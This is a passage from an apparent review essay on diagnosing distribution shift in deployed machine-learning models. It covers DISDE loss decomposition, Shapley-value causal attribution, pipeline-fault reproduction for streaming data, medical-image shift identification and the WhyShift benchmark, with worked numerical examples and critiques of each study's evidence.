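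The closest evidence concerns what experts want and like. *Diagnosing Concept Drift with Visual Analytics* (2020) drew on consultations with a meteorological researcher and three machine-learning practitioners, which revealed a need to analyse where and why drift happens. In one case, someone had moved a camera to a different angle. In *Visual Drift Detection for Sequence Data Analysis of Business Processes* (2020), 12 experts evaluated a tool that displays changes in how a business operates, and rated its usefulness somewhat higher than its ease of use. However, people can find a display useful and still choose the wrong repair.

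A better test would give engineers shifts whose causes the researchers know, show the explanation to only half of the engineers, and measure the model's loss after each engineer responds. It should include cases like the faulty cuffs and the sicker patients, where the right responses can be opposite even though the map is the same. Without such cases, the test could miss the harm a clear map might do by making engineers more confident in whichever cause they thought of first.

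## Can a fall in performance be traced to its source?

Maps such as Kulinski and Inouye's describe how the data moved, but they don't show which changes made the model perform worse. Attribution methods take the rise in a model's loss from source to target and divide it among the parts of the distribution that changed. An engineer can then ignore changes that didn't raise the loss. One family of methods divides the rise between changes in the inputs and changes in how outcomes depend on them. Another divides it among the steps of a causal process.

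### Comparing errors on shared inputs

*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) introduces a method of the first kind, DISDE (distribution shift decomposition). It is meant for engineers who have enough labelled target cases to measure a model's error but too few to train a new model.

To measure the harm from a Y|X shift, the engineer should hold the inputs fixed and compare the loss under the old and new relations. The difficulty is deciding which inputs to hold fixed. Suppose a hospital takes over a model from a clinic that had no older patients:

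| | Younger | Middle-aged | Older | All patients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of source patients | 60% | 40% | 0% | 100% |
| Share of target patients | 30% | 40% | 30% | 100% |
| Model's error in the source | 10% | 20% | unknown | 14% |
| Model's error in the target | 12% | 26% | 40% | 26% |

If the engineer held the inputs fixed at the target's mix, the calculation would need the model's error on older patients under the old relation. The source has no such patients, so nobody knows that figure. DISDE therefore compares the two relations on a shared distribution of inputs, with density

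s(x) ∝ p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

This is large only where the source and the target both have many cases. In the example it gives 0.6 × 0.3/0.9 = 0.2 for younger patients, 0.4 × 0.4/0.8 = 0.2 for middle-aged ones and zero for older ones, so the shared distribution is half younger and half middle-aged. DISDE then goes from the source to the target in three steps:

1. Change the inputs from the source's mix to the shared mix and keep the old relation. The error rises from 14% to 15%.
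2. Keep the shared mix and change the relation. The error rises from 15% to 19%.
3. Keep the new relation and change the inputs from the shared mix to the target's. The error rises from 19% to 26%.

If R_p(x) and R_q(x) are the model's average losses on source and target cases with inputs x, the general formula is

target loss − source loss = (E_s[R_p] − E_p[R_p]) + E_s[R_q − R_p] + (E_q[R_q] − E_s[R_q])

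The first and third terms measure input shift, and the second measures Y|X shift. Of the 12 points in the example, the first term accounts for 1, the second for 4 and the third for 7. Most of the third term comes from the older patients. Their outcomes may also follow a different pattern from the one that older patients near the clinic would have shown, but we can't tell from the data, and DISDE counts the whole term as input shift.

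Nobody can sample from the shared distribution directly, so Cai and colleagues reweight the cases they have. They train a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. If the two samples are the same size, the classifier's probability that a case came from the target estimates q(x)/(p(x) + q(x)), which is the weight a source case needs. Target cases get the weight p(x)/(p(x) + q(x)). Neither weight can exceed 1, whereas the ordinary importance weight q(x)/p(x) can become very large. Other definitions of the shared distribution, such as the smaller of the two densities, led to similar conclusions.

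Each term suggests a type of response. If the first is large, the target has more of the cases that were already hard, and reweighting the source data may help. If the second is large, the model may need new outcomes or a missing input. If the third is large, it may need data on cases that were rare or absent in the source. Rauba and colleagues' complaint that attribution doesn't identify what action to take still applies, since Cai and colleagues themselves describe DISDE as helping people choose between interventions they have already thought of.

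### Three repairs on census data

Cai and colleagues tested these suggestions on a model that uses American census data to predict whether a person has a job. They constructed three shifts and tried one repair on each. The middle columns show how many percentage points each step contributed to the fall in accuracy.

| Shift | Step 1: inputs | Step 2: relation | Step 3: inputs | Repair | Accuracy on the target |
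| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| West Virginia to Maryland, education left out | 0.8 | 6.3 | 1.4 | Add education | 61% → 70% |
| Only people up to 25, to all ages | 0.2 | 0.0 | 17.2 | Train on more people of all ages | 66% → 73% |
| Too many people up to 25, to all ages | 2.0 | 0.3 | 5.2 | Reweight the source | 69% → 80% |

DISDE attributed most of each fall to the correct source. In the first case, people in Maryland have more education on average, and education affects employment, so leaving education out of the inputs made the relation between the remaining inputs and employment differ between the states. But the large middle term doesn't show that the missing variable is education. An analyst would have to think of that, and other missing variables could produce the same term.

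The third case is harder to interpret. The largest term is still the one that points to collecting new data, but Cai and colleagues chose reweighting because the source now included some people of every age and the first term had grown. Reweighting worked well. They acknowledge that the division between the two input terms can be somewhat arbitrary, so an engineer who acted only on the largest term might have paid for an unnecessary survey. They also knew how they had made each shift, and they didn't report testing each repair on the other shifts. The experiment therefore shows that a suitable repair can work, but not how often DISDE would lead someone to choose one.

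In a further experiment, Cai and colleagues used DISDE to explain why a repair failed. A network trained to classify satellite images from before 2013 did worse on images from 2016 onwards. They applied the decomposition to the network's internal features instead of the raw pixels. With plain training, the two feature terms accounted for 2.8 and 4.6 points of the fall, and the relation term for almost nothing. They then trained a network to match its features across the two periods. The feature terms shrank to 0.3 and 1.5 points, but the relation term grew to 5.3, and accuracy on the later images was no better. Zhao and colleagues had identified this danger in theory, and in this case an engineer could have measured it with DISDE.

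Later studies try to find which cases account for these totals. Liu and colleagues built on DISDE to find input regions where the relation changed most, and *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) tests for subgroups with especially large falls in performance.

### Swapping one mechanism at a time

A split into inputs and relation is coarse when a model has dozens of inputs that affect one another. Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues (2021), in *Why did the distribution change?*, use a causal graph to make finer divisions. If an analyst knows the direct causes of each variable, the joint distribution factors into one piece per variable:

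P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ | its causes) × … × P(Xₙ | its causes)

Each piece is a causal mechanism, and the outcome is one of the variables. The method replaces the old mechanisms with the new ones, one at a time, and records how much each replacement changes the quantity of interest.

In a case study, Budhathoki and colleagues used the 1994 census to ask why more men than women earned over $50,000. In their graph, education affects occupation, and both affect income, so the mechanisms are P(education), P(occupation | education) and P(income | education, occupation). They swapped the men's mechanisms for the women's and attributed nearly the whole gap to P(occupation | education), meaning that men and women with the same education worked in different occupations. The attribution didn't explain why, so they turned to other research on subject choice and caring responsibilities. The result also depended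 on their choice of variables, since they kept only two of the 14 other attributes in the data. The study compared two distributions without a predictive model, so it didn't measure a fall in performance or test a repair.

The contribution of a mechanism usually depends on which others the analyst has already replaced. To avoid choosing an order, Budhathoki and colleagues use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. It averages each mechanism's contribution over every possible order:

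share of mechanism d = average over all orders of [v(d and the mechanisms before it) − v(the mechanisms before it)]

where v is the total change after replacing the mechanisms in the brackets. The shares always add up to the whole change, and a mechanism that stayed the same gets zero.

*Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2022) applies the same rule to a model's loss. Here v is the rise in average loss when only some of the mechanisms have changed. No real dataset contains such a mixture of old and new mechanisms, so the paper simulates one by reweighting source cases. Each case's weight is the product of the new-to-old probability ratios for the changed mechanisms.

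The causal graph has to come from outside the two datasets because the same rise in loss can come from a change in P(X) if X causes Y, or from a change in P(Y) if Y causes X. The rise should be attributed to a different mechanism in each case.

### A share of the blame is not the gain from a repair

Suppose a model's loss was 0.10 before a shift and is 0.30 after it. With only P(X) changed it would be 0.14, and with only P(Y|X) changed it would be 0.22. There are two orders in which to make the changes:

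| Order | Added by the change in inputs | Added by the change in relation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inputs first | 0.14 − 0.10 = 0.04 | 0.30 − 0.14 = 0.16 |
| Relation first | 0.30 − 0.22 = 0.08 | 0.22 − 0.10 = 0.12 |
| Average (Shapley share) | 0.06 | 0.14 |

Either repair would lower the loss by more than the last row shows. Undoing the change in the relation would lower it by 0.16, from 0.30 to 0.14, rather than by 0.14. Undoing the change in the inputs would lower it by 0.08 rather than 0.06. The two reductions add up to 0.24, which is more than the whole rise of 0.20, because the changes add an extra 0.04 to the loss when they occur together and undoing either one removes all of it. Shapley values give half of that 0.04 to each change.

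A fault's share of the rise in loss can also be larger than the gain from repairing it. Suppose two faults, one in a form and one in a laboratory feed, each delete the same blood test from every record. Either fault alone raises the loss from 0.10 to 0.20, and so do both together. Each fault has a share of 0.05, but repairing only one leaves the loss at 0.20.

The useful figure for deciding which mechanism to restore first is the current loss minus the loss with only that mechanism restored. Zhang and colleagues' method has to estimate both losses to calculate exact Shapley values, so it could report the difference without further estimation. The difference is only a guide, because most repairs don't restore the old distribution. If a hospital's patients are now older, for example, it can't bring back the earlier age distribution, but it can train a new model that handles older patients better.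 This might recover more or less performance than the difference suggests. The engineer also has to weigh the gain against the cost of the repair, which no attribution includes.

Zhang and colleagues tested one such repair. They trained a model to predict deaths in intensive care at four hospitals in the American Midwest and applied it to four hospitals in the South. To create a known shift, they made patients under 63 five times as likely as older ones to enter the training data. The Brier score, the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, was 0.0366 worse in the South. Using the method, they attributed 0.0108 of this difference, or 29.5%, to age. When they added older Midwestern patients and retrained, the gap between the regions shrank by 36.6%, and the score in the South improved by 10.8%.

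The repair did better than retraining on the 250 available Southern patients or on the merged data, which is evidence that attribution can point to something useful. But neither the 36.6% nor the 10.8% can be used to check the 29.5%. The 36.6% depends on the new model's performance in both the Midwest and the South, and the 10.8% is a proportion of the whole score, which includes errors unrelated to the shift. Zhang and colleagues left repairs for the other mechanisms, such as the relation of vital signs to age, to future work.

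### Scanners and annotators

A segmentation model that outlines multiple sclerosis lesions on brain scans may do worse at a new hospital because the scanners there produce different images or because the expert annotators there draw the outlines differently. *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts* (Gordaliza, Molchanova and colleagues, 2025) used Shapley values to separate these effects. In its causal graph, the scanner affects the image, and the image and the annotator together determine the outline. The data came from 53 patients at four centres, with outlines by seven annotators.

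In one experiment, a model was trained on one annotator's outlines and tested on another's. In the other, a model was trained on data from three centres and tested on data from the fourth. The table shows the spread of the results and the average contributions to the change in the Dice score, which measures how well two outlines overlap.

| What the researchers changed | Attributed to annotation | Attributed to scanning |
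| --- | --- | --- |
| Annotator | 7.4% ± 8.9% | 1.6% ± 7.1% |
| Centre | 2.6% ± 5.8% | 6.5% ± 9.1% |

On average, the larger share went to whatever the researchers had changed. But the spreads are larger than the averages, so a hospital with a single new scanner or annotator couldn't rely on this ranking. The smaller shares may reflect real differences that the researchers failed to remove. For instance, Gordaliza and colleagues suggest that different annotators may have labelled different sets of cases. They had no true shares to compare with their estimates, and they propose using simulations to provide them.

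The paper recommends standardising annotation when a model moves between annotators and harmonising scanners when it moves between centres, but it tests neither. Which change caused the fall still matters a good deal. If the scanner is responsible, the model may be missing lesions. If the annotator is responsible, the model may be drawing the same outlines as before while a different expert marks the lesions differently, and retraining would only teach it the new expert's habits.

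### When the assumptions fail

These methods return numbers even when their assumptions are false, and a wrong causal graph can make those numbers misleading. In a simulation by Zhang and colleagues, only P(Y|X) had changed. With the correct graph, the method gave the inputs a share of zero, but with the arrow reversed, it divided the change between P(Y) and P(X|Y). A reversed arrow still gives a valid way of factoring the distribution, so the shares add up and an engineer can't detect the error from the output. DISDE avoids this problem because it needs no graph, but its answer is coarser. *Multiply-Robust Causal Change Attribution* (Quintas-Martinez, Bahadori and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that needs only an ordering of the variables in which causes come before effects, rather than a full graph.

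Every method here depends on overlap between the source and target inputs. In the example with no older patients in the source, DISDE places their errors in its third term, where the engineer can see them. Zhang and colleagues' method only reweights source cases, so its estimates would leave out 30% of the target. Quintas-Martinez and colleagues combine reweighting with a regression that predicts the missing values, but the regression would have to extrapolate for older patients. If the source and target share no inputs, DISDE doesn't give a valid result either.

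A hidden common cause is harder to notice. Suppose more smokers start to attend a clinic that doesn't record smoking. Smoking makes both coughs and pneumonia more likely, so the share of patients with a cough changes, and the risk of pneumonia given a cough may change too. DISDE would attribute the fall in performance partly to input shift and partly to Y|X shift. A causal method whose graph lacks smoking would split the fall between two mechanisms, and an engineer might look for two events when there was only one.

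Without outcomes from the target, nobody can calculate the loss that these methods divide. Some methods explain changes in predictions instead. *ShapShift* (Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues, 2026) attributes changes in a model's average prediction, such as a bank's predicted approval rate, to changes in the make-up of the cases. This requires no outcomes, but a model's predictions can change without becoming worse. Other methods estimate the loss. *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance* (Decker, Thon and colleagues, 2024) estimates how a shift in the inputs affects performance and divides the estimate among the inputs. Such an estimate can miss the harm if the relation between inputs and outcomes has also changed. *TRACE* (Anjidani, Tehrani and colleagues, 2026), which breaks down the risk of replacing one model with another, assumes that P(Y|X)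 stays the same, so its breakdown has no term for a Y|X shift.

Even when every assumption holds, small samples can make the shares unreliable. Zhang and colleagues simulated a shift in which the Y|X change had a true share of 0.17. With 1,000 cases, the estimator they used in the hospital study had a typical error of about 0.18, larger than the share itself. With 50,000 cases, the error was about 0.04. The hospital study had 250 target patients, so its figure for age may be quite imprecise. Standard errors help readers judge how precise such figures are. For the Maryland shift, DISDE's relation term of 6.3 points had a standard error of about one point, which leaves little doubt that it was the largest term.

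### From a share to an explanation

Feng, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies*, try to estimate how much of a fall in performance is due to each variable, without using a causal graph. They first split the fall much as DISDE does. Then, for each set of variables, they measure how well a shift confined to that set would explain why performance changed differently across groups of patients. The method still needs a guess about what a confined shift looks like, but a guess that fits the data badly gets a low score.

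They applied it to a model that predicts whether patients will return to hospital within 30 days. Its accuracy was 70% on patients in general and 53% on patients with heart failure, mainly because of input shift. Comparing averages would have helped little, since nearly every variable differed significantly between the two groups. The decomposition gave the largest shares to two diagnoses, one for drug-related or toxic conditions and one for mental and substance use disorders in remission. This made sense to clinicians at the hospital because more than 80% of its heart failure patients reported current or past use of drugs or other substances.

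Feng and colleagues tested repairs on a different model, which predicts whether people have public health insurance. Its accuracy fell from 84% in Nebraska to 66% in Louisiana, mostly because of a Y|X shift in which income mattered most. Revisions using the variables that their method ranked highest did at least as well as revisions using those that a standard random forest ranked highest. The test compared two ways of choosing variables, so it doesn't show whether either works better than a repair made without an attribution.

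The right repair for the readmission model depends on why the two diagnoses are more or less common among heart failure patients. Feng and colleagues note that the patients may differ, which favours retraining, or staff may document the same condition differently, which favours changing how the hospital keeps its records. If the two causes produce the same records, the shares will also be the same.

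## Can a change in the world be told from a fault in the data?

Feng and colleagues' heart failure patients may differ from other patients or may only have different records, and engineers in many fields have to choose between explanations like these. In the music-streaming example of Leest and colleagues, subscribers' recorded activity falls either because people listen less or because a join between two tables failed. The service may need to retrain or recalibrate its model in the first case, and should repair the pipeline in the second. It has to wait 37 days for outcomes, because it makes each prediction a week before a subscription expires and counts a subscriber as lost only if they haven't renewed 30 days after that.

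### Two estimators with opposite assumptions

Leest and colleagues compared two ways of estimating the model's performance in the meantime. Importance weighting assumes that the world changed, and gives more weight to the outcomes of inactive source users. Optimal transport, in the form developed by Decker and colleagues, assumes that only the records changed. It pairs target users with source users to minimize the total squared distance between their recorded inputs, then gives each target user the outcome of the paired source user.

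Suppose 80% of source users are active and 20% are inactive, and 10% of active users and 60% of inactive ones leave. The model predicts that users with zero recorded activity will leave, so its error is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 40% = 16%. Now the share of users with zero recorded activity rises to 50%.

- If these users really are inactive and behave like inactive source users, the error is 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 40% = 25%.
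- If the join failed for a random 37.5% of users, the zeros belong to the 20% of users who are inactive and to another 30% who are active. The model predicts that all of them will leave, which is wrong for 90% of the active ones. The error is 0.5 × 10% + 0.2 × 40% + 0.3 × 90% = 40%.

Importance weighting estimates 25% in both cases. Optimal transport has to pair some of the zeros with active source users, so it estimates 40% in both. Each estimate is correct if its method's assumption holds, but the recorded inputs don't show which assumption does.

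Leest and colleagues found the same pattern with real subscription data and simulated shifts. The table shows the average error in the estimated F1 score.

| What changed | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Users' behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| The join | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

The 0.01 probably makes the service look better than it is, because the researchers simulated the change in behaviour by drawing low-activity users more often, which keeps P(Y|X) almost the same by construction. When both things changed, assuming no change would have been more accurate than using the service. The error of that assumption is the size of the change in F1, which was smaller for the mixture than for either change alone. This suggests that the two changes partly cancelled out.

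Optimal transport is still a sensible choice for a known fault, such as a speckled camera lens, because the fault doesn't change what is in front of the camera. A fall in activity, by contrast, often changes who will leave. Decker and colleagues prove that if a shift changes each case's outcome probabilities by at most ε, and the loss lies between 0 and 1, the estimated loss is within 2ε of the true one. When they simulated camera damage on several image collections, over 85% of the transferred labels were correct.

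### How pipeline records identify the fault

The service can tell the two explanations apart if its software records whether each user's join succeeded. In the example above, a failed join would leave a mismatch marker on 37.5% of users, and 20% of the remaining users would be inactive, as before. If people really listened less, there would be no new markers. Leest and colleagues describe similar records for six common faults, and a way to reproduce each fault on source data:

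| Fault | Useful record | How to reproduce it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missing field | Whether the value was missing before the software filled it in | Delete and refill the value for the same share of cases |
| Failed join | Whether each case found a match | Delete and refill every column from the joined table |
| Outdated summary | The age of the stored summary | Use an older summary of the same age |
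| Delayed events | How far processing has fallen behind | Drop the latest events and recalculate |
| Changed mapping | The raw inputs next to the resulting values | Apply the new mapping to the source inputs |
| Software update | The version that processed each case | Process the same share of cases with the new version |

Their method then estimates the model's current performance in four steps:

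1. Compare the records from the source and the target, and list the faults that have appeared.
2. Reproduce these faults on source cases, whose outcomes are known.
3. Weight the source cases to match the target population, using only inputs that the faults haven't affected, or only target cases that they missed.
4. Run the model on the altered cases and compare its predictions with the outcomes.

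To estimate the gain from a repair, the engineer does this again without the fault in question:

gain from repairing fault j = performance with every fault except j − performance with every fault

Both terms use the target population, and estimating them doesn't require outcomes from the target.

Suppose the join fails for 20% of the streaming users, and 37.5% of the users with a successful join are inactive. Half of all users again have zero recorded activity, but the true error is now 31%, so both earlier estimates are wrong. The method would weight the source until 37.5% of its users were inactive, set the activity of a random 20% to zero, and correctly estimate the error at 31%. Repairing the join would lower the error by 10 percentage points, to 21%. The same repair would have lowered it by 13 points in the source population, because more of those users were active and the fault adds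 error mainly for active users.

This works only if the join fails at random. If it fails mostly for people with a new version of the app, who might also be younger and more active, the users whose joins succeed no longer represent everyone.

### Results with simulated faults

Leest and colleagues tested the method on 12 public datasets whose source and target populations differ, and on three datasets that cover a period of time (subscriptions, taxi trips and loans). They added the faults themselves. The table gives average errors in the estimated F1 score, in hundredths, when the faults were missing fields and failed joins.

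| Estimate | 12 public datasets | Subscriptions | Loans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assume no change | 4.8 | 11.2 | 2.9 |
| Importance weighting | 4.0 | 9.9 | 3.5 |
| Optimal transport | 12.2 | 15.7 | 4.2 |
| Reproduce the faults only | 4.0 | 10.2 | 3.1 |
| Reproduce the faults and the population | 2.6 | 6.8 | 3.4 |

Reproducing both changes usually gave the best estimate, for this fault and the others. The F1 score for loans was an exception, although the full method did best on accuracy and AUROC there.

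An engineer could use the estimates of repair gains to separate important faults from trivial ones, but not to choose between two repairs of similar value. For missing data in the subscription dataset, repairs raised F1 by an average of 0.033, and the estimate was off by 0.016. For the 12 public datasets, the gain was 0.021 and the error was 0.007. Accounting for the change in population reduced the average error for every type of fault and every measure of performance.

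Leest and colleagues also simulated 12 weeks of monitoring. In week 6, the join to the user profile table failed for many users, but repairing it would have gained little. A changed mapping of payment methods did more harm. In week 9, correcting the units in which the software recorded money was by far the most valuable repair. The method ranked it first, while a version that ignored the change in population estimated its value as slightly below zero. In week 12, refreshing an outdated summary of listening activity would have lowered the F1 score, because the model would have missed more of the subscribers who left.

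The method failed in week 8, when the model's performance dropped sharply. The share of subscribers who left had nearly doubled in a week, and performance would have dropped even without the simulated faults. Nobody established the reason. The method can't reproduce a change that leaves no trace in the pipeline records or the unaffected inputs, such as a rival's price cut that makes similar users more likely to leave.

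The main tests were also easier than real use, because the researchers gave the method a correct list of the faults. In a separate test with four faults at once, the estimates improved as the researchers listed more of them, and listing just one was enough to beat importance weighting on every dataset. They didn't test what happens when an engineer identifies the wrong fault. Real pipelines also have longer chains of operations than the ones in these experiments.

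### Do companies have the records?

Most companies seem to keep some of the necessary records but make little use of them. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* draws on seven focus groups with 37 practitioners. Data faults were the dominant type of failure and came up in six of the groups. Teams usually stored software versions and settings, but nobody automatically compared them with the alarms. One team spent two weeks tracing a rise in false positives to a changed setting in an early step of the pipeline.

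Only two groups had diagrams of how data flowed through their pipelines. One used its diagram to find the filter that was shrinking its sample. The other had needed a few months to notice that a filter was excluding a quarter of its data, so a diagram helps to locate a fault only after someone suspects one. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a literature review, lists data quality and input drift as separate things to monitor, but an engineer has to look at them together to diagnose a problem.

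### Identifying the kind of shift in medical images

Hospitals have a similar problem with models that read images. If a model starts to report pneumonia more often, more patients may have it, or a new scanner may produce images that look more like pneumonia. Rescaling the model's outputs can correct for a change in prevalence but may make the predictions worse if the scanner caused the increase. In *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, first posted in November 2024, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues try to tell these cases apart without any outcomes from the target.

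They combine the model's outputs with features from a second network, which has learned to summarize images without any labels. The two signals pick up different changes. On 1,000 chest X-rays, a test of the outputs detected every change in prevalence but only 5% of changes in the proportion of women. A test of the image features detected all the changes in the proportion of women but only 65% of the changes in prevalence. The full procedure is:

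1. Compare the outputs and the image features between the source and the target. If neither differs significantly, report no shift.
2. Otherwise, use the outputs to estimate how common the disease is in the target.
3. Resample the source so that the disease is equally common there.
4. Compare the image features again. If they no longer differ, report a prevalence shift.
5. If they still differ, the images have changed. Compare the outputs again. If they differed before the resampling but no longer do, report a mixed shift. Otherwise, report a covariate shift.

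The researchers created shifts by resampling real chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs, for example by raising the share of X-rays with pneumonia from 4% to 20%. In the version of the paper published in September 2025, the method used 500 target images, or 250 breast examinations with four images each, and identified 91% of prevalence shifts, 87% of covariate shifts and 75% of mixed shifts. In a longer version, which tested mixed shifts with 1,000 images, it identified all of them in the retinal photographs, 79% in the mammograms, and between 75% and 97% in the chest X-rays, depending on the collection and on what else had changed. The method made more mistakes when shifts were subtle or samples were small.

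The result for mixed shifts may matter most in practice, since Butler and colleagues expect several factors to change together in healthcare. The method can also misclassify a covariate shift as a mixed one. Suppose a new scanner makes healthy lungs look cloudy, so the model predicts pneumonia in 30% of patients instead of 20%. Step 2 may then overestimate prevalence. After the resampling, the outputs may match while the image features still differ, and the method would indicate a mixed shift even though pneumonia is no more common than before. One of the paper's reviewers raised a similar objection, that a change in outputs may only show that the model performs poorly on new images.

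The experiments provide some evidence that the method can identify scanner changes even when they affect the predictions. In one collection of chest X-rays, the output test detected 75% of the scanner changes, so these changes often did affect the predictions, and the method still identified more than 80% of them correctly with 500 images. On mammograms, the output test detected only 25% of scanner changes, so the method's success there is weaker evidence.

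*Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) classifies this method as root cause analysis, but the method identifies the kind of shift, not its cause. New scanners and new patients can both cause covariate shift, and adjusting the images to look alike would be a reasonable response only to the scanners. Another reviewer pointed out that the researchers hadn't tested any repairs, so the practical value of identifying the kind of shift remains unproven.

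### What an engineer needs besides the inputs

Outcomes from the target would distinguish a real change from a data fault in some of these cases. In the streaming example, 35% of users leave if they have really become less active, but only 20% leave if the join failed. But outcomes couldn't distinguish the failed join from a holiday during which a random 37.5% of users stopped listening and then renewed as usual. They also couldn't distinguish the clinic's faulty form from the wildfire smoke.

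The mismatch marker does distinguish the holiday from the failed join. Even without a marker, an engineer could look up some users with zero recorded activity in the original listening log. After the failed join, 60% of them would have events there, so checking ten users would almost certainly reveal the fault. But if the app had stopped sending events, the log would be empty too and every join would succeed, so neither check would reveal the fault. Pipeline records reveal only faults in the steps they cover.

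Knowing how the data are produced can fill some of these gaps. One team in the focus groups saw its model's predictions shift in every customer group. This suggested an internal fault, because a holiday or a sales campaign often affects only some groups. The cause was an outage in a system that supplied the data.

Such knowledge can even replace outcomes from the target, as Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022) show in *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift*. They worked with a healthcare provider whose records listed only 40.5% of 121,329 adults tested for COVID-19 as vaccinated. According to public data, the true figure for the region was between 75.7% and 90.3%, probably because many people had been vaccinated elsewhere. If the provider added a question about vaccination to its intake form, the recorded share would jump even though nobody's health had changed.

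Suppose the records list 40% of patients as vaccinated, and 5% of these patients and 8% of all patients need hospital care. The other 60% then have a risk of 10%. The new question raises the recorded share to 80%. If vaccinations had been missing from the records at random, the newly listed patients also have a risk of 5%, so the risk for the remaining 20% must be (8% − 0.8 × 5%)/0.2 = 20%. The provider can calculate this without new outcomes and without knowing how many people are really vaccinated. Zhou and colleagues prove that such a calculation is possible more generally when values go missing at random, even though the number missing can't be determined from the data.

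But if the records had always been complete and vaccination had really risen from 40% to 80%, the risk for unvaccinated patients could have stayed at 10%. The recorded vaccination rates are the same in both cases, so the engineer has to find out whether the form changed.

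## Do repairs matched to the diagnosis work better?

An engineer who knows that a vaccination rate rose because of a new intake form can choose a repair that fits the form. Experiments are needed to show whether matched repairs work better than the ones engineers would have tried anyway. Nobody seems to have compared engineers who had a diagnosis with engineers who didn't, but several researchers have designed a repair from a diagnosis and compared it with something else.

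### One benchmark, many kinds of shift

Liu and colleagues built the WhyShift benchmark to find out which kinds of shift occur in real tabular data and whether any one method handles them all. They trained more than 86,000 configurations of 22 algorithms, including tree ensembles, robust optimization and methods meant to correct for unbalanced groups. For each source-target pair, they used DISDE, Cai and colleagues' decomposition, to divide a standard tree-based model's drop in accuracy between input shift and Y|X shift.

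The table shows the seven moves they studied most closely. The last column gives R², the share of variation in target accuracy that a linear fit on source accuracy explains.

| Prediction and move | Fall in accuracy (points) | Share due to a changed relation | R² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Change of address, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
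| Long taxi trips, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Public health insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Severe road accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Public health insurance, New York, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income, mostly younger to mostly older people | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

Liu and colleagues created the last move artificially because nearly all the natural moves involved large Y|X shifts. Among moves that lowered performance by more than 8 percentage points, Y|X shift accounted for over half of the drop in 87.2% of cases, though the paper's introduction gives 80%. It isn't clear how many moves either percentage covers. The paper gives 169, but that is also the number of all possible moves in the six natural settings, one of which lowered performance by only 6.4 points, and 87.2% of 169 isn't a whole number. The percentages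 probably describe a smaller group. Both percentages also come from census and traffic data, and Liu and colleagues expect Y|X shifts to be rarer in images, where the input usually contains most of what determines the label.

Miller and colleagues found that models that do better on the source also do better on the target. The R² column shows that this held fairly well when the inputs changed, but poorly when the relation between inputs and labels did. The ranking of the algorithms also changed from one source-target pair to another, so an engineer can't simply adopt the algorithm that did best in an earlier comparison.

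But the engineer couldn't have chosen an algorithm from the kind of shift alone either. Robust optimization was competitive on the moves to Hawaii and Bogotá but did poorly on the move to Puerto Rico, although Y|X shift dominated all three. Choosing each method's settings with labelled target data helped more, substantially improving both robust optimization and tree ensembles on the Puerto Rican data. Three ways of choosing settings with source data gave similar results to one another.

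*Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts*, a set of slides by WhyShift coauthor Namkoong, describes an attempt to use a diagnosis to target robust optimization. From Nebraska to Louisiana, the relation between income and insurance coverage changed most, so the researchers tried protecting the model only against changes in selected variables. Performance varied a lot with the variables they selected. In a wider analysis of 10,000 robust models, the type of model, such as tree-based or linear, mattered more than the set of shifts it guarded against.

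### English in Puerto Rico

Liu and colleagues' case study goes further than naming the kind of shift. Their model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. It was right about 81.7% of people in California and 71.4% in Puerto Rico, and they looked for the people whose outcomes had changed most:

1. Weight the source and target cases so that both follow DISDE's shared distribution of inputs.
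2. Train one model on the weighted source cases and another on the weighted target cases.
3. Fit a small decision tree that predicts how far apart the two models' predictions are.
4. Pick out the branch of the tree where they differ most.

The branch contained college-educated people who worked at least 34.5 hours a week in fields such as management, finance, law and education. Liu and colleagues reasoned that these jobs require communication, and that Puerto Rico mainly speaks Spanish. The model had no information about language, so they went back to the census and added each person's proficiency in English. Accuracy in California hardly changed, while accuracy in Puerto Rico rose to 79.7%, which cut the loss from 10.3 points to 2.1. (These accuracies come from Liu and colleagues' preprint of July 2023. The published version repeats the losses of 10.3 and 2.1, but the accuracies in its charts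 imply 9.6 and 1.8.)

The improvement is large, but it doesn't show that language caused the shift. Only 10.6% of the people in the Puerto Rican data earn more than $50,000, compared with 41.1% in California. A rule that predicted a low income for everyone would be right about 89% of the time in Puerto Rico, more often than the repaired model. In California, people who speak little English probably tend to earn less. A model that has learned this will predict low incomes for many Puerto Ricans and will usually be right, even if wages there are low for reasons unrelated to language. An engineer who had seen a few hundred Puerto Rican incomes could have got much of the benefit by raising the model's cut-off for predicting a high income.

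It is also unclear how much the diagnosis contributed. The decision tree found a group of people, but the researchers thought of language themselves, and they say prior knowledge guided that choice. Someone who knew only that the model was moving from California to Puerto Rico might have thought of language too.

South Dakota serves as a control. The same model lost 9.9 points there, with 65% of the loss due to a Y|X shift similar in size to Puerto Rico's. Adding English proficiency, the repair designed for Puerto Rico, brought no significant improvement. This is evidence that the repair has to fit the particular shift, though a full comparison would also need a repair designed for South Dakota and tried in Puerto Rico.

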